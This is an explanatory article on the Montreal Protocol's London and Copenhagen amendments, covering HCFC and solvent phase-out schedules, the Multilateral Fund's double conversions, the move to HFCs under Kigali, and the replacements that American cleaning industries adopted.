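Annex C lists the 34 HCFCs as "transitional substances". Countries had to report how much they produced, imported and exported in 1989 and in each year after the amendment took effect for them, but the amendment did not limit how much they could use. The annex gives no ODPs for HCFCs, so governments could not yet add them up in ODP tonnes. For both new annexes, countries also had to report feedstock separately, so they would know how much carbon tetrachloride went into other chemicals, even though that amount did not count towards the limit.

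Governments addressed the use of HCFCs in a separate, non-binding text, UNEP's *Resolution on ozone-depleting substances*. They resolved to use HCFCs only where no better alternative existed, to keep them out of markets that ozone-depleting chemicals did not already serve, and to recover and recycle them where possible. They aimed to replace HCFCs by 2020 if they could and by 2040 at the latest. The Geneva draft had included a tighter option, later dropped, that would have restricted HCFCs mainly to refrigeration and foam insulation, with a few solvent and medical uses.

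The same resolution shows that many governments already considered the methyl chloroform schedule too slow. They promised to end its use "as soon as possible" and asked the technical panel to find the earliest feasible dates. The amendment required the parties to consider a faster schedule in 1992.

Developing countries accepted the longer list as part of a larger bargain. The London amendment gave them ten more years to meet each limit, as long as they used no more than 0.2 kilograms of Annex B substances per person. It also set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries would pay the added cost of switching. Britain offered at least $9 million over three years, and $15 million if other major consumers joined. Most delegations in Geneva had wanted states to ratify all the amendments as a single package, and the London meeting followed that plan, so a government could not accept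 the Fund's new terms and refuse the solvent controls. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

### What Copenhagen changed

The parties met in Copenhagen from 23 to 25 November 1992. The table compares the schedules they had set in London with those they adopted in Copenhagen, which appear in the *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* on Likumi.lv, Latvia's online collection of laws. All dates are 1 January, and the percentages show how much of the base level a developed country could still consume.

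| Substances | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten further CFCs | 80% from 1993, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 | 80% from 1993, 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 15% from 1995, zero from 2000 | 15% from 1995, zero from 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform | 100% from 1993, 70% from 1995, 30% from 2000, zero from 2005 | 100% from 1993, 50% from 1994, zero from 1996 |
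| HCFCs | Reporting only | 100% of a special cap from 1996, 65% from 2004, 35% from 2010, 10% from 2015, 0.5% from 2020, zero from 2030 |
| HBFCs | Not listed | Zero from 1996 |

The base level is 1989 consumption, and the cap for HCFCs also includes a share of CFC consumption. Production limits for the CFCs and solvents followed the same percentages, but allowed an extra 10 to 15% of the base to supply developing countries. The parties could also exempt uses they agreed were essential.

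Copenhagen made the largest difference to methyl chloroform. Under the London schedule, a country could have consumed a total of seven times its 1989 amount from 1993 through 2004, with two years at 100%, five at 70% and five at 30%. The Copenhagen schedule allowed only twice the 1989 amount, with one year at 100% and two at 50%. If the base was the 717,000 tonnes that Western Europe, the United States and Japan produced in 1989, the change cut permitted consumption by about 3.6 million tonnes.

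Copenhagen tightened the controls on carbon tetrachloride less, because London had already set an 85% cut for 1995. Neither agreement limited it before then, although it had the highest ODP of any substance in Annex B. The Geneva draft had included a freeze from 1992, but governments dropped it.

Developing countries kept the slower timetable for methyl chloroform, which set each deadline ten years after the London date. According to UNEP's *Annex B*, they had to freeze consumption in 2003, cut it by 30% in 2005 and by 70% in 2010, and end it in 2015.

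Shortly before the Copenhagen meeting, negotiators had largely agreed on timetables for the two solvents, methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride. UNEP's *Report of the Legal Drafting Group on Possible Adjustment and Amendment* (1992), dated 21 November, contains no competing figures in those timetables. Its article on HCFCs still had several, including an end date of 2015, 2020 or 2030.

### How the HCFC cap works

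From 1996, a developed country's yearly consumption of HCFCs could not exceed

cap = 3.1% of its 1989 CFC consumption + its 1989 HCFC consumption

with every amount in ODP tonnes. The second part covers existing uses of HCFCs, and the first gives users of CFCs room to switch.

A country that consumed 100,000 ODP tonnes of CFCs and 5,000 ODP tonnes of HCFCs in 1989 would have a cap of 3,100 + 5,000, or 8,100 ODP tonnes. If its only HCFC were HCFC-22, which has an ODP of 0.055, it could consume 8,100 ÷ 0.055, or about 147,000 tonnes. That is 62% more than the roughly 91,000 tonnes it would have consumed in 1989. The table shows the later cuts for the same country.

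| From | Share of the cap | ODP tonnes | Tonnes of HCFC-22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1996 | 100% | 8,100 | 147,000 |
| 2004 | 65% | 5,265 | 96,000 |
| 2010 | 35% | 2,835 | 52,000 |
| 2015 | 10% | 810 | 15,000 |
| 2020 | 0.5% | 41 | 740 |
| 2030 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Because the cap is in ODP tonnes, users have a reason to choose HCFCs with lower ODPs. If the country used only HCFC-141b, with an ODP of 0.11, it could consume just 74,000 tonnes in 1996.

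The 3.1% allowance was generous compared with what experts thought users would need. In 1989 the technical panel expected HCFCs to take over at most 30% of the CFC market by 2000. If one tonne of HCFC replaced each tonne of CFC in that share, the allowance would be enough even if the HCFCs had an average ODP of about 0.10 (3.1 ÷ 30), nearly twice that of HCFC-22. The last draft before Copenhagen had left the figure open between 2.5 and 3.5%, which would have capped this country at 7,500 to 8,500 ODP tonnes.

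The end date attracted more attention than the percentage. In *Montreal Protocol revised in Copenhagen*, a 1993 report for American heating and cooling engineers, Miro and Cox described permission to use HCFCs until 2030 as a major victory for the industry. Various governments and many environmental groups had wanted a ban as early as 2005.

The final 15 years add very little, however. The yearly limits from 1996 to 2029 add up to 14.2 times the cap, or about 115,000 ODP tonnes for the example country, and less than 4% of that falls after 2014. A ban from 2005 would have removed 39%, so industry gained a good deal by avoiding the earliest date, though mostly between 2005 and 2014. Over the whole period, the country could do about as much long-run damage with HCFCs as it had done with 14 months of CFC use at the 1989 rate, although the damage from HCFCs would come sooner.

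The controls on HCFCs were weaker than those on the solvents in other ways too. They limited consumption but not production, so a country could make as much as it liked for export. The ban on trade with countries outside the treaty did not apply to HCFCs, and the parties agreed only to consider, by 1996, whether to extend it. The parties moved the London guidelines on restraint into the treaty itself, but required countries only to "endeavour to ensure" that they followed them. The November draft had offered both that wording and a stronger duty to "ensure" it.

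### Banning a substitute before it spread

Hydrobromofluorocarbons (HBFCs) are similar to halons but contain hydrogen, which is roughly how HCFCs differ from CFCs. Companies saw them as possible replacements for halons in fire extinguishers. The Copenhagen amendment banned their production and consumption from 1996, except for uses that the parties agreed were essential, and banned trade in them with countries outside the treaty. Producers did not get the usual extra allowance for supplying developing countries.

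The ban on HBFCs seems to have met little resistance. Its text in the November draft contains no competing options, while the article on HCFCs has many. The most likely reason is that HBFCs had no large market. By 1992, chemical companies and makers of cooling equipment were planning to use HCFCs to move away from CFCs, but few firms depended on HBFCs. Copenhagen also added methyl bromide, a fumigant that farmers already used widely, but froze it rather than banning it.

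### Why adding a chemical takes longer than tightening a limit

The parties can change the Protocol's controls by adjustment or by amendment. An adjustment changes the limits on a substance already listed. In 1990, it needed a two-thirds majority of the parties voting, and that majority had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption. Once adopted, it bound every party automatically six months after official notification. An amendment can add substances, but it binds only the states that ratify it. The London Amendment also replaced the consumption test for adjustments with separate majorities of developing countries and of other parties, so the largest users lost their extra weight in the vote.

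The parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment in London on 29 June 1990. The adjustments, which set faster cuts for the original CFCs and halons, took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), part of a US treaty collection. The amendment, which covered the solvents, took effect 17 months later, on 10 August 1992.

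The London amendment took effect later than planned. Governments had set a start date of 1 January 1992, provided that 20 states had ratified by then. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) shows that the United States, Britain, Germany, four other states and the European Community ratified just before the deadline, between 18 and 27 December 1991. The Community did not count in addition to its members, and the total was still only about 15. South Africa accepted the amendment on 12 May 1992, and it took effect after the required 90 days.

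| Event | Date | Years after the 1987 signing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First limit on the original CFCs | 1 July 1989 | 1.8 |
| London Amendment agreed | 29 June 1990 | 2.8 |
| London Amendment in force | 10 August 1992 | 4.9 |
| First limit on methyl chloroform (a freeze) | 1 January 1993 | 5.3 |
| First cut in methyl chloroform | 1 January 1994 | 6.3 |
| First limit on carbon tetrachloride | 1 January 1995 | 7.3 |
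| First limit on HCFCs | 1 January 1996 | 8.3 |

Slow ratification explains only part of these gaps. Governments took almost three years to agree on the London controls, and they chose 1993 as the start of the methyl chloroform freeze before anyone knew how long ratification would take. The missed deadline therefore did not postpone the freeze. At most, the need to ratify may have led negotiators to drop the Geneva draft's 1992 freeze, which would have delayed the freeze by one year.

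Companies also reacted before the law required it. By 1991, when the United States had begun taxing methyl chloroform, American production was 17% below its 1989 level, so the 1993 freeze required no further cuts from American producers as a group. The freeze served mainly to stop production from rising again while governments agreed on cuts.

Once a chemical was under control measures, governments could act much faster. At Copenhagen, they moved the methyl chloroform phase-out nine years earlier through an adjustment, which parties to the London Amendment did not have to ratify. Controlling HCFCs still required an amendment, because the London Amendment had added them to Annex C in 1990 only for reporting.

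States that did not ratify the London Amendment were not bound by its limits, but they risked losing their suppliers. Under the amendment's trade rules, a country that had not accepted the controls on a substance was treated as a non-party for that substance, even if it belonged to the original treaty. Early in 1993 Britain's Global Atmosphere Division (1993), a government office, warned that other parties would stop trading the ten additional CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform with any party that had not ratified the amendment or submitted its data by May.

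## Were HCFCs a bridge away from CFCs or a new problem?

In industrial countries, HCFCs mostly worked as a bridge. They were a few percent as damaging to ozone as the CFCs they helped replace, and they probably allowed governments to end CFC use sooner. In developing countries, the transition took much longer. HCFC use there kept growing while industrial countries were cutting back, and many factories that had switched to HCFCs had to convert again. Total atmospheric chlorine from HCFCs did not peak until 2021.

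### How large the HCFC market became

In 1989 the treaty's technical panel expected HCFCs to take over at most 30% of the CFC market by 2000. Atmospheric measurements allow a rough check on that forecast, because a gas stops building up when yearly emissions equal yearly losses.

*A decrease in radiative forcing and equivalent effective chlorine from hydrochlorofluorocarbons* (Western, Daniel and colleagues, 2024) found that the chlorine carried by HCFCs in the atmosphere peaked in 2021 at about 322 ppt, five years earlier than the latest projection. If we assume for simplicity that all of it was in HCFC-22, the most abundant HCFC, the air held about 4.9 million tonnes of the gas. HCFC-22 lasts about 12 years, and emissions roughly equal removal at the peak, so dividing by 12 gives emissions of roughly 410,000 tonnes a year.

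HCFC-22 emissions were already 140,000 tonnes in 1985, so the increase was about 270,000 tonnes. That is 27% of the roughly one million tonnes of CFCs the world made in 1985. This share is close to the panel's upper limit, but HCFCs took two decades longer to get that far. The 27% is also a generous estimate of how much HCFCs replaced, since demand for HCFC-22 in air conditioners would have grown without any treaty. If CFC demand had kept growing by 3% a year, as UNEP assumed in 1989, 270,000 tonnes would have been only 9% of the market by 2021.

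The damage to ozone was small relative to the tonnage. At an ODP of 0.055, emissions of 410,000 tonnes equal about 23,000 ODP tonnes, or 2.4% of the CFCs that producers reported making in 1986. Including HCFC-141b, which has a higher ODP, would raise the share, but not above 4%. Because HCFCs are short-lived, they did somewhat more damage than these ODP-based figures indicate during the decades when chlorine was highest.

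Most of the later growth must have come from developing countries, because the caps on industrial countries fell from 2004 onward. Developing countries' reported production and consumption of HCFC-141b peaked in 2013.

### Three gases after the peak

The decline has barely begun. The trade news site Cooling Post reports a drop of less than 1% between 2021 and 2023. If emissions had stopped, the level of a gas with a 12-year lifetime would have fallen by about 15% in those two years. Emissions were therefore still at least 94% of the amount needed to hold the level steady.

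The three main HCFCs are also behaving differently. The feedstock figures in the table come from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2026), which advises the treaty's parties.

| Gas | Main uses that release it | ODP | Recent emissions | Feedstock use in 2024 (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HCFC-22 | Air conditioning, refrigeration | 0.055 | Falling | 990,395 |
| HCFC-142b | Blowing foams | 0.065 | Falling | 314,881 |
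| HCFC-141b | Blowing foams, cleaning | 0.11 | Rose from 2017 to 2021 | 10,000–100,000 |

The rise in HCFC-141b is puzzling because reported production for foams and solvents was falling at the time. The panel describes a model that estimates emissions from reported production and the leak rates of different foams. Its estimates are generally somewhat lower than the atmospheric measurements but follow the same trend from 1990 to 2017, after which the two diverge. Either there is a growing source that does not match reported production, or the model has a fault that did not show before 2017. Scrapped refrigerators could be part of the explanation, since their foam releases the gas. Unreported production is another possibility. Luke Western, the lead author of the 2024 study, notes in the University of Bristol's *The last ozone-layer damaging chemicals to be phased out are finally falling*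 that UNEP reported illegal HCFC production in 2020.

HCFC-141b will keep leaking long after production ends. In the panel's model, most of what remains in products by 2040 will be in spray foam and insulating panels inside buildings. Recovering it before demolition would probably cost more than recovering gas from refrigerators.

HCFC-22 poses a different problem because so much of it is used as feedstock to make other chemicals. The amount used this way in 2024 weighed about as much as all the CFCs made in 1985. Chemical companies turn most of it into tetrafluoroethylene, the raw material for non-stick coatings and similar plastics, and they use HCFC-142b to make another family of fluorinated plastics. Feedstock use of HCFC-142b grew by 9% in a single year. Feedstock production has grown so much that the world now makes more ozone-depleting chemicals by weight than it did in 2002, even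 though production for other uses has collapsed.

How much of this escapes is disputed. The panel calls the emitted quantity "relatively minor to insignificant", depending on how well plants contain it. Reimann and colleagues estimated a typical loss of 3.6% for feedstock chemicals. If that rate applied to HCFC-22, about 36,000 tonnes would escape each year. Those emissions would eventually maintain about 28 ppt of chlorine in the air, 9% of the 2021 peak for all HCFCs, even after every country had met its phase-out date.

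### HCFC-141b, the solvent that was no better

The case for HCFCs depends on their being much less harmful to ozone than the chemicals they replaced. HCFC-141b was much less harmful than CFC-113, but not than methyl chloroform. The treaty gives it an ozone-depletion potential of 0.11, against 0.8 for CFC-113 and 0.1 for methyl chloroform. Replacing CFC-113 with the same weight of HCFC-141b therefore cut a factory's damage to ozone by 86%, while replacing methyl chloroform with it increased the damage by 10%. By the lifetimes that scientists accepted in 1991, HCFC-141b would also stay in the air nearly twice as long as methyl chloroform.

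Users wanted it anyway because it dissolved grease well and they could use it with few changes to their equipment. EPA's 2004 report on the American cleaning industry describes it as a "near-drop-in replacement" for both older solvents. The table shows the report's estimates of American use in millions of pounds. The last two columns convert these estimates to ODP tonnes using the treaty's values.

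| Year | Methyl chloroform | CFC-113 | HCFC-141b | All three (ODP tonnes) | HCFC-141b's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | 228 | 46.8 | 6.8 | 27,700 | 1% |
| 1993 | 133 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 9,800 | 4% |
| 1994 | 22.8 | 7.8 | 20.3 | 4,900 | 21% |
| 1995 | 20.4 | 3.3 | 33.3 | 3,800 | 44% |

By 1995 HCFC-141b was the largest remaining source of ozone damage in American solvent cleaning. But total damage had fallen by 86% in three years, and HCFC-141b had contributed little to that decline. Use of the two older solvents fell by 251 million pounds, while use of HCFC-141b rose by 26.5 million. Even if every new pound of HCFC-141b replaced a pound of an older solvent, that would explain only about a tenth of the drop in their use. Most users cut their consumption, changed to water-based cleaning or found some other solvent.

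HCFC-141b use in 1995 equalled a quarter of the CFC-113 that American cleaners had used in 1986. By 2000 the share had fallen to 9%, well below the 30% that the technical panel had allowed for across the whole CFC market. The comparison overstates HCFC-141b's role as a CFC substitute, because some of it replaced methyl chloroform.

In aerosol cleaners, HCFCs were a step backwards. Many makers had moved to hydrocarbons, which do not deplete ozone, after the United States restricted CFC propellants in the late 1970s. According to EPA, HCFC-141b later replaced the remaining CFC-based aerosol cleaners and "much of the hydrocarbon substitute cleaners". This was a regrettable substitution in the strict sense, because users gave up hydrocarbons for an ozone-depleting chemical that governments considered temporary.

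From 1997, EPA banned HCFC-141b in vapour degreasing, in which a machine boils a solvent and lets the vapour condense on dirty parts. It still allowed hand wiping, flushing and aerosol use. EPA's report dates the decline in HCFC-141b use to this ban, but its figures show that use had already dropped from 33.3 million pounds to 24.9 million in 1996. Use hardly changed in 1997, then fell by almost half, to 13.1 million pounds, in 1998. It stayed between 11 and 14 million pounds a year until 2003, when the United States ended production and imports.

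Even then, companies kept using it. They had stockpiled about 18 million pounds and used 12.6 million of that in 2003 alone, mostly in aerosols. EPA expected most of the stockpile to last through 2005. A rival, HCFC-225, had ODPs of only 0.025 to 0.033 for its two forms and remained legal to produce until 2015, but American use never reached 0.6 million pounds a year in this period. Companies used far more of the more harmful HCFC, and an ODP-weighted national cap was too weak an incentive to change that.

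### Tighter limits in 1995, 1999 and 2007

The Copenhagen Amendment capped HCFCs only for industrial countries. In 1995 the parties to the Montreal Protocol, in *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, made three changes:

- they lowered the CFC-based part of the industrial countries' cap from 3.1 to 2.8%;
- they reserved the last 0.5% of consumption, allowed from 2020 until 2030, for servicing refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment that already existed;
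- they gave developing countries their first HCFC limits, a freeze from 2016 at the 2015 level and an end date of 2040.

The first change was small, lowering the cap of the country in the earlier example from 8,100 to 7,800 ODP tonnes. The limits for developing countries were weaker still, because the base year lay 20 years in the future. Every tonne of HCFC use that a country added before 2015 would raise its limit for the following 24 years.

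The Beijing Amendment of 1999 closed two gaps that the Copenhagen Amendment had left. It required industrial countries, which had previously faced limits only on HCFC consumption, to freeze HCFC production from 2004, and it extended the ban on trade with countries outside the controls to HCFCs. It did not bring any phase-out date forward.

The large change came in 2007, when the parties agreed to speed up the whole schedule. By then governments also had a climate reason to act, because HCFC-22 warms the climate 1,910 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century. Industrial countries had to get down to 25% of their cap in 2010 instead of 35%. The table shows developing countries' consumption limits before and after the decision.

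| From | 1995 schedule | 2007 schedule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | No limit | 100% of the 2009–2010 average |
| 2015 | No limit | 90% |
| 2016 | 100% of the 2015 level | 90% |
| 2020 | 100% | 65% |
| 2025 | 100% | 32.5% |
| 2030 | 100% | 2.5% on average, for servicing |
| 2040 | Zero | Zero |

From 2016 through 2039, the old schedule would have let a developing country consume a total of 24 times its 2015 amount. The new one allows 8.7 times its 2009–2010 average. This would have cut permitted consumption by 64% even if use had not grown between 2009–2010 and 2015, and because use was growing quickly, the cut was larger. The parties made this change by adjustment, so it needed no new ratification.

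The supply of HCFC-141b is now ending too. China's environment ministry allocated no production quota for it in 2026, for domestic use or export, and from 1 January banned its use in making most polyurethane foam. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel expects that countries still using HCFC-141b will have to finish converting as stocks run down.

### Paying to convert the same factory twice

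In the 1990s the Multilateral Fund paid many foam and refrigeration companies in developing countries to change from CFCs to HCFCs.

The Fund encouraged this by judging projects largely on dollars spent per ODP kilogram eliminated. Replacing a kilogram of CFC-11 in foam with a kilogram of HCFC-141b eliminates 0.89 ODP kilograms, nearly as much as the full kilogram eliminated by switching to a hydrocarbon such as pentane. But pentane burns easily, so a factory using it needs ventilation, spark-free machinery and safer storage, whereas it could use HCFC-141b in much of its existing equipment. The HCFC project therefore usually looked cheaper, especially for small companies. The calculation did not include the cost of replacing HCFC-141b later.

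Officials knew that a second conversion would follow. From 1999, the Fund's executive committee required any government proposing an HCFC project to acknowledge that the company would get no money to convert again. That rule did not last after the 2007 decision, which required countries to cut HCFCs within a few years. Some of the largest users were companies that the Fund had already converted once. In 2010 the committee agreed to pay the full eligible cost of second conversions where a country needed them to meet its targets up to the 35% cut in 2020, or where they were the cheapest way to cut ODP tonnes.

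Converting twice can cost less than converting once. Suppose a factory can move straight to pentane for $500,000, or switch to HCFC-141b for $100,000 now and to pentane in 15 years. At a discount rate of 5%, the later conversion costs about $240,000 in today's money, so the two conversions together cost $340,000, which is $160,000 less than moving straight to pentane. Converting twice saves money as long as the switch to HCFC-141b costs less than $260,000. The company may also need new machinery after 15 years anyway. These costs are invented for illustration, and they leave out the ozone damage in the meantime and the risk that the second conversion leads to another temporary chemical.

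The developing country that asked in 1989 for time to move directly from CFCs to a lasting replacement wanted to avoid this second conversion. Granting its request would have avoided HCFCs but risked years of extra CFC emissions. For foams, at least, lasting alternatives proved workable. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel cites an estimate that developing countries have used alternatives other than fluorocarbons for about 80% of the HCFC-141b they have replaced. Makers of household and commercial refrigerators have largely moved to hydrocarbons. German companies were already selling refrigerators made with hydrocarbons in 1993, so some of the factories that the Fund converted to HCFC-141b could have skipped it.

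Hydrocarbons were harder to adopt elsewhere. The panel still worries about small companies that handle flammable mixtures without proper safety measures, and about spray foams applied on building sites. For those users, HCFC-141b may have been the only affordable way to give up CFCs in the 1990s.

### From HCFCs to HFCs

Many companies replaced HCFCs with HFCs, which do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. In an article republished by Climate Home News, Duncan Brack of the think tank Chatham House reports that HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15% a year before governments controlled it. Continued growth would have added an estimated 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100.

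The climate harm from HFCs was not new, because CFCs and HCFCs are also strong greenhouse gases. At their peak in 2021, HCFCs trapped about 62 milliwatts of extra heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly 3% as much as the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air. Replacing HCFC-22 with an HFC that has a similar warming effect was more a missed chance to help the climate than an added harm to it.

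Governments spent seven years negotiating over whether the ozone treaty should control HFCs, which do not harm ozone. Supporters argued that the treaty had created the market for HFCs, so its parties had a duty to deal with them. Some developing countries objected that they were only starting to phase out HCFCs and did not want another costly commitment. The negotiations led to the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which Brack summarises as follows.

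| Countries | Freeze | First cut | Final cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial countries | None | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2024 | 2029 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, Iran, Iraq, Pakistan and the Gulf states | 2028 | 2032 | 85% by 2047 |

The Kigali Amendment reduces the use of HFCs without ending it. Like the original HCFC cap, it leaves room for switching from the older chemicals, in this case by including a share of each country's HCFC allowance in its HFC baseline.

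For most developing countries, the first HFC cut comes one year before the main HCFC end date of 2030. A company that moves from HCFC-22 to an HFC late in the 2020s will face falling supplies of the new refrigerant almost at once. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes governments as completing the HCFC phase-out and cutting HFCs "simultaneously". The overlap gives companies a strong reason to skip HFCs, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reports that countries phasing out HCFCs in foams are trying to avoid the HFCs that warm the climate most. Some companies can't easily do so. In Southeast Asia, makers of water heaters and commercial refrigerators still use HFC-245fa, partly because strict energy-efficiency rules require better insulation than some cheaper foams provide.

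HFC use began to fall much sooner after the amendment that controlled it than HCFC use did. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. By October 2026 the Fund had approved first-stage HFC plans in 91 countries, worth $174.5 million. In November 2026 governments agreed on a $695 million budget for the Fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million carried over, according to the Ozone Secretariat. That budget covers both HCFCs and HFCs, so it does not show how much the second conversion costs.

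Making HCFC-22 also produces HFC-23, which warms the climate 14,800 times as much as carbon dioxide. Atmospheric measurements still show more HFC-23 than countries report emitting, and the same meeting asked scientists for further analysis. Plants can go on making HCFC-22 as a feedstock indefinitely, so this problem will continue after its use as a refrigerant ends.

### Was the bridge worth building?

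Whether HCFCs helped the ozone layer depends on how much longer CFC use would have continued without them. Two calculations from the 1990s indicate roughly how much that delay would have mattered.

In the 1991 assessment, temporarily replacing a fifth of CFCs with an HCFC that had a 20-year atmospheric lifetime added 18% to the total excess of chlorine over its 1985 level, while ending CFCs and carbon tetrachloride three years earlier cut it by 33%. If the benefit of an earlier phase-out is roughly proportional to the time gained, HCFCs were worth using if they brought that phase-out forward by at least about 20 months. In 1992 governments brought it forward by four years, at the same meeting where they accepted HCFC use until 2030. HCFC-22 also lasts about 12 years rather than 20, so it adds less to the chlorine excess than the HCFC in the assessment.

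In *Ozone Depletion Potentials, Global Warming Potentials, and Future Chlorine/Bromine Loading*, a chapter of the 1994 assessment, Solomon, Wuebbles and colleagues examined what governments could still gain by going further. They measured each option by its effect on chlorine and bromine above the 1980 level, added up over the next 50 years.

| Change from full compliance with the treaty | Effect on the 50-year total |
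| --- | --- |
| End farm, structural and industrial emissions of methyl bromide in 2001 | −13% |
| Never release the halons in existing equipment | −10% |
| End all HCFC emissions by 2004 | −5% |
| Never release the CFCs in existing equipment | −3% |
| Keep making extra CFCs at 20% of the 1992 level through 2002, ending by 2005 | +9% |

Ending HCFCs early would have helped, but less than action on methyl bromide or halons. If companies had responded to a 2004 deadline by staying with CFCs, extra CFC production of about 11% of the 1992 level (5 ÷ 9 × 20%) through 2002 would have cancelled the gain. This supports the producers' argument that an early deadline was risky, though it does not show that companies would have stayed with CFCs. American solvent users, for example, gave up CFC-113 and replaced only a little of it with HCFCs.

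The 5% estimate may also be too low. It dates from before developing countries had any HCFC limits, and their HCFC use later grew enough to keep total HCFC chlorine rising for about 25 more years. The estimate also covers only ozone damage, leaving out the climate effects and the cost of converting factories twice.

The need for HCFCs varied by use. In air conditioning, the main alternatives in 1990 were toxic or flammable, and HCFC-22 was already a proven and much milder product. But in aerosol cleaning, HCFC-141b displaced hydrocarbons that were already on the market. Governments could have allowed HCFCs in air conditioning and refused them in aerosol cleaning. The Geneva draft of March 1990 contained roughly this kind of restriction, but the parties dropped it.

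The parties could also have set an earlier base year for developing countries. The 1995 schedule let those countries build HCFC factories without a limit for two decades, and the Fund then had to help pay for converting many of them. A freeze at late-1990s levels would have left room to replace CFCs in existing factories while discouraging companies from building new ones around a chemical that was due to be phased out. It might have cost more at first, because growing industries would have needed hydrocarbons or HFCs sooner, and donors would have had to pay for some of that.

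## What replaced the solvents once they were listed, and how are new substances caught?

Methyl chloroform has almost disappeared from the air since governments listed it, while carbon tetrachloride has fallen by only a little over a quarter. Many American users of the old solvents switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning altogether, but a larger share, by weight of solvent used, switched to other solvents. One replacement, n-propyl bromide, also depletes ozone, as does dichloromethane, an older solvent whose emissions have grown quickly. The parties to the Protocol have studied both chemicals but have not limited either.

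### The two solvents in the air

Methyl chloroform peaked at about 130 ppt in 1992 and had fallen to about 1.4 ppt by 2020, roughly 1% of the peak. These figures use current calibration scales, which give lower values than some measurements made around 1990.

Methyl chloroform's concentration fell quickly because the gas has a short lifetime. EPA puts it at five years, so without emissions the concentration drops by 18% a year. At that rate, the 60 ppt present in 1999, just under half the peak, would have fallen to about 0.9 ppt by 2020. The actual concentration was about 0.5 ppt higher. Continuing emissions of about 2,400 tonnes a year would explain the difference, but so would a lifetime about half a year longer. Some of the gas may also be coming out of the sea. EFCTC, a European industry body, cites a paper on this by Wang, Solomon and colleagues, *Ocean Outgassing of Methyl Chloroform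 as an Underestimated Source of Emission*.

Carbon tetrachloride peaked at about 107 ppt around 1990 and was still at about 77 ppt in 2020. If all emissions had stopped in 1990, it would have fallen to about 34 ppt by 2020, based on EPA's figure of 26 years for its lifetime. Emissions continue partly because chemical plants still use it as an exempt feedstock, including to make the refrigerants now replacing HFCs (NOAA 2022). NOAA estimates that ending all feedstock emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals would bring the ozone layer's recovery forward by almost four years, largely because of carbon tetrachloride.

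The longer list also improved the outlook for ozone-depleting gases as a whole. *Halocarbon Scenarios for the Future Ozone Layer and Related Consequences*, a chapter by Madronich, Velders and colleagues in the 1998 international assessment, compared successive versions of the treaty. It used equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine, the sum of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, with extra weight for bromine.

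| Rules in force | Equivalent chlorine in 2050 (parts per billion) |
| --- | --- |
| No treaty, 3% growth a year | About 17 |
| 1987 treaty | About 9 |
| London, 1990 | About 4.6 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | About 2.2, rising again later |
| Changes of 1995 and 1997 | About 2.0, roughly the 1980 level |

The changes agreed in London and Copenhagen together removed 6.8 of the 9 parts per billion that the 1987 treaty would have allowed. That reduction combines the effects of listing the solvents and ending CFC production, both of which governments agreed to at the same meetings.

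### What users chose instead

EPA's 2004 report on American solvent cleaning estimates how former users of ozone-depleting solvents were cleaning by then. The figures are rough.

| Method | Electronics | Metal | Precision parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cleaning | 60% | 5% | – |
| Water and detergent | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| Hydrocarbon cleaner, then a water rinse | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| Another solvent | 25% | 66% | 80% |

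Weighted by how much ozone-depleting solvent each industry used in 1986, the shares are about 60% for other solvents, 23% for the two water-based methods and 17% for no cleaning. The solvent share is probably too high, because the metal figures include firms that had always used trichloroethylene.

Most of the electronics firms remaining in the United States found that they could stop washing soldering residue off circuit boards, although electronics firms had insisted that they needed CFC-113 to do it. They changed the flux, a paste that helps solder flow, to one with 2 to 5% solids instead of the traditional 10 to 40%. The new flux left so little residue that it could stay on the board. EPA cites one company that spent $25,000 on the change and saved at least $100,000 a year. The 60% figure leaves out much of the industry, because a lot of electronics manufacturing moved abroad in the same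 years. The American firms that remained made mostly military, medical and aerospace equipment, which needs more thorough cleaning.

Firms that cleaned metal parts first tried water. One company cut its use of methyl chloroform by 17,000 gallons a year and saved almost $100,000 annually. But water left some parts rusty, dried slowly and did not work well on wax or complicated shapes. In the late 1990s some firms went back to boiling solvents in degreasing machines, most often using trichloroethylene.

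Many of them were therefore returning to trichloroethylene, since smog rules and fears about cancer had earlier pushed users from it to methyl chloroform. Metal degreasing used about 72 million pounds of trichloroethylene in 1998, compared with 244 million pounds of methyl chloroform in 1986, though nobody knows how much of the 1998 figure came from returning users. In December 2024 EPA issued a rule to end all uses of trichloroethylene because it endangers health, but court challenges delayed parts of the rule.

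Makers of precision parts such as gyroscopes and disk drives mostly chose fluorinated solvents. These cost far more than the old solvents, which had sold for about $0.60 to $1.20 a pound.

| Replacement | Price per pound, early 2000s | Main drawbacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trichloroethylene and similar solvents | Up to $2 | Toxic |
| n-Propyl bromide | About $4 | Toxic, depletes ozone |
| Hydrofluoroethers (HFEs) | $16–17 | Mild cleaners, warm the climate |
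| HFC-4310mee | About $18 | Mild cleaner, warms the climate 1,500 times as much as carbon dioxide |

Better equipment made the expensive solvents affordable. A DuPont study found that refitted degreasing machines lost 79% less solvent, so replacing the losses at $18 a pound would cost about as much as replacing the old machine's losses at $3.80. DuPont had an interest in this result because it developed HFC-4310mee, but firms could use the same equipment to save on any solvent.

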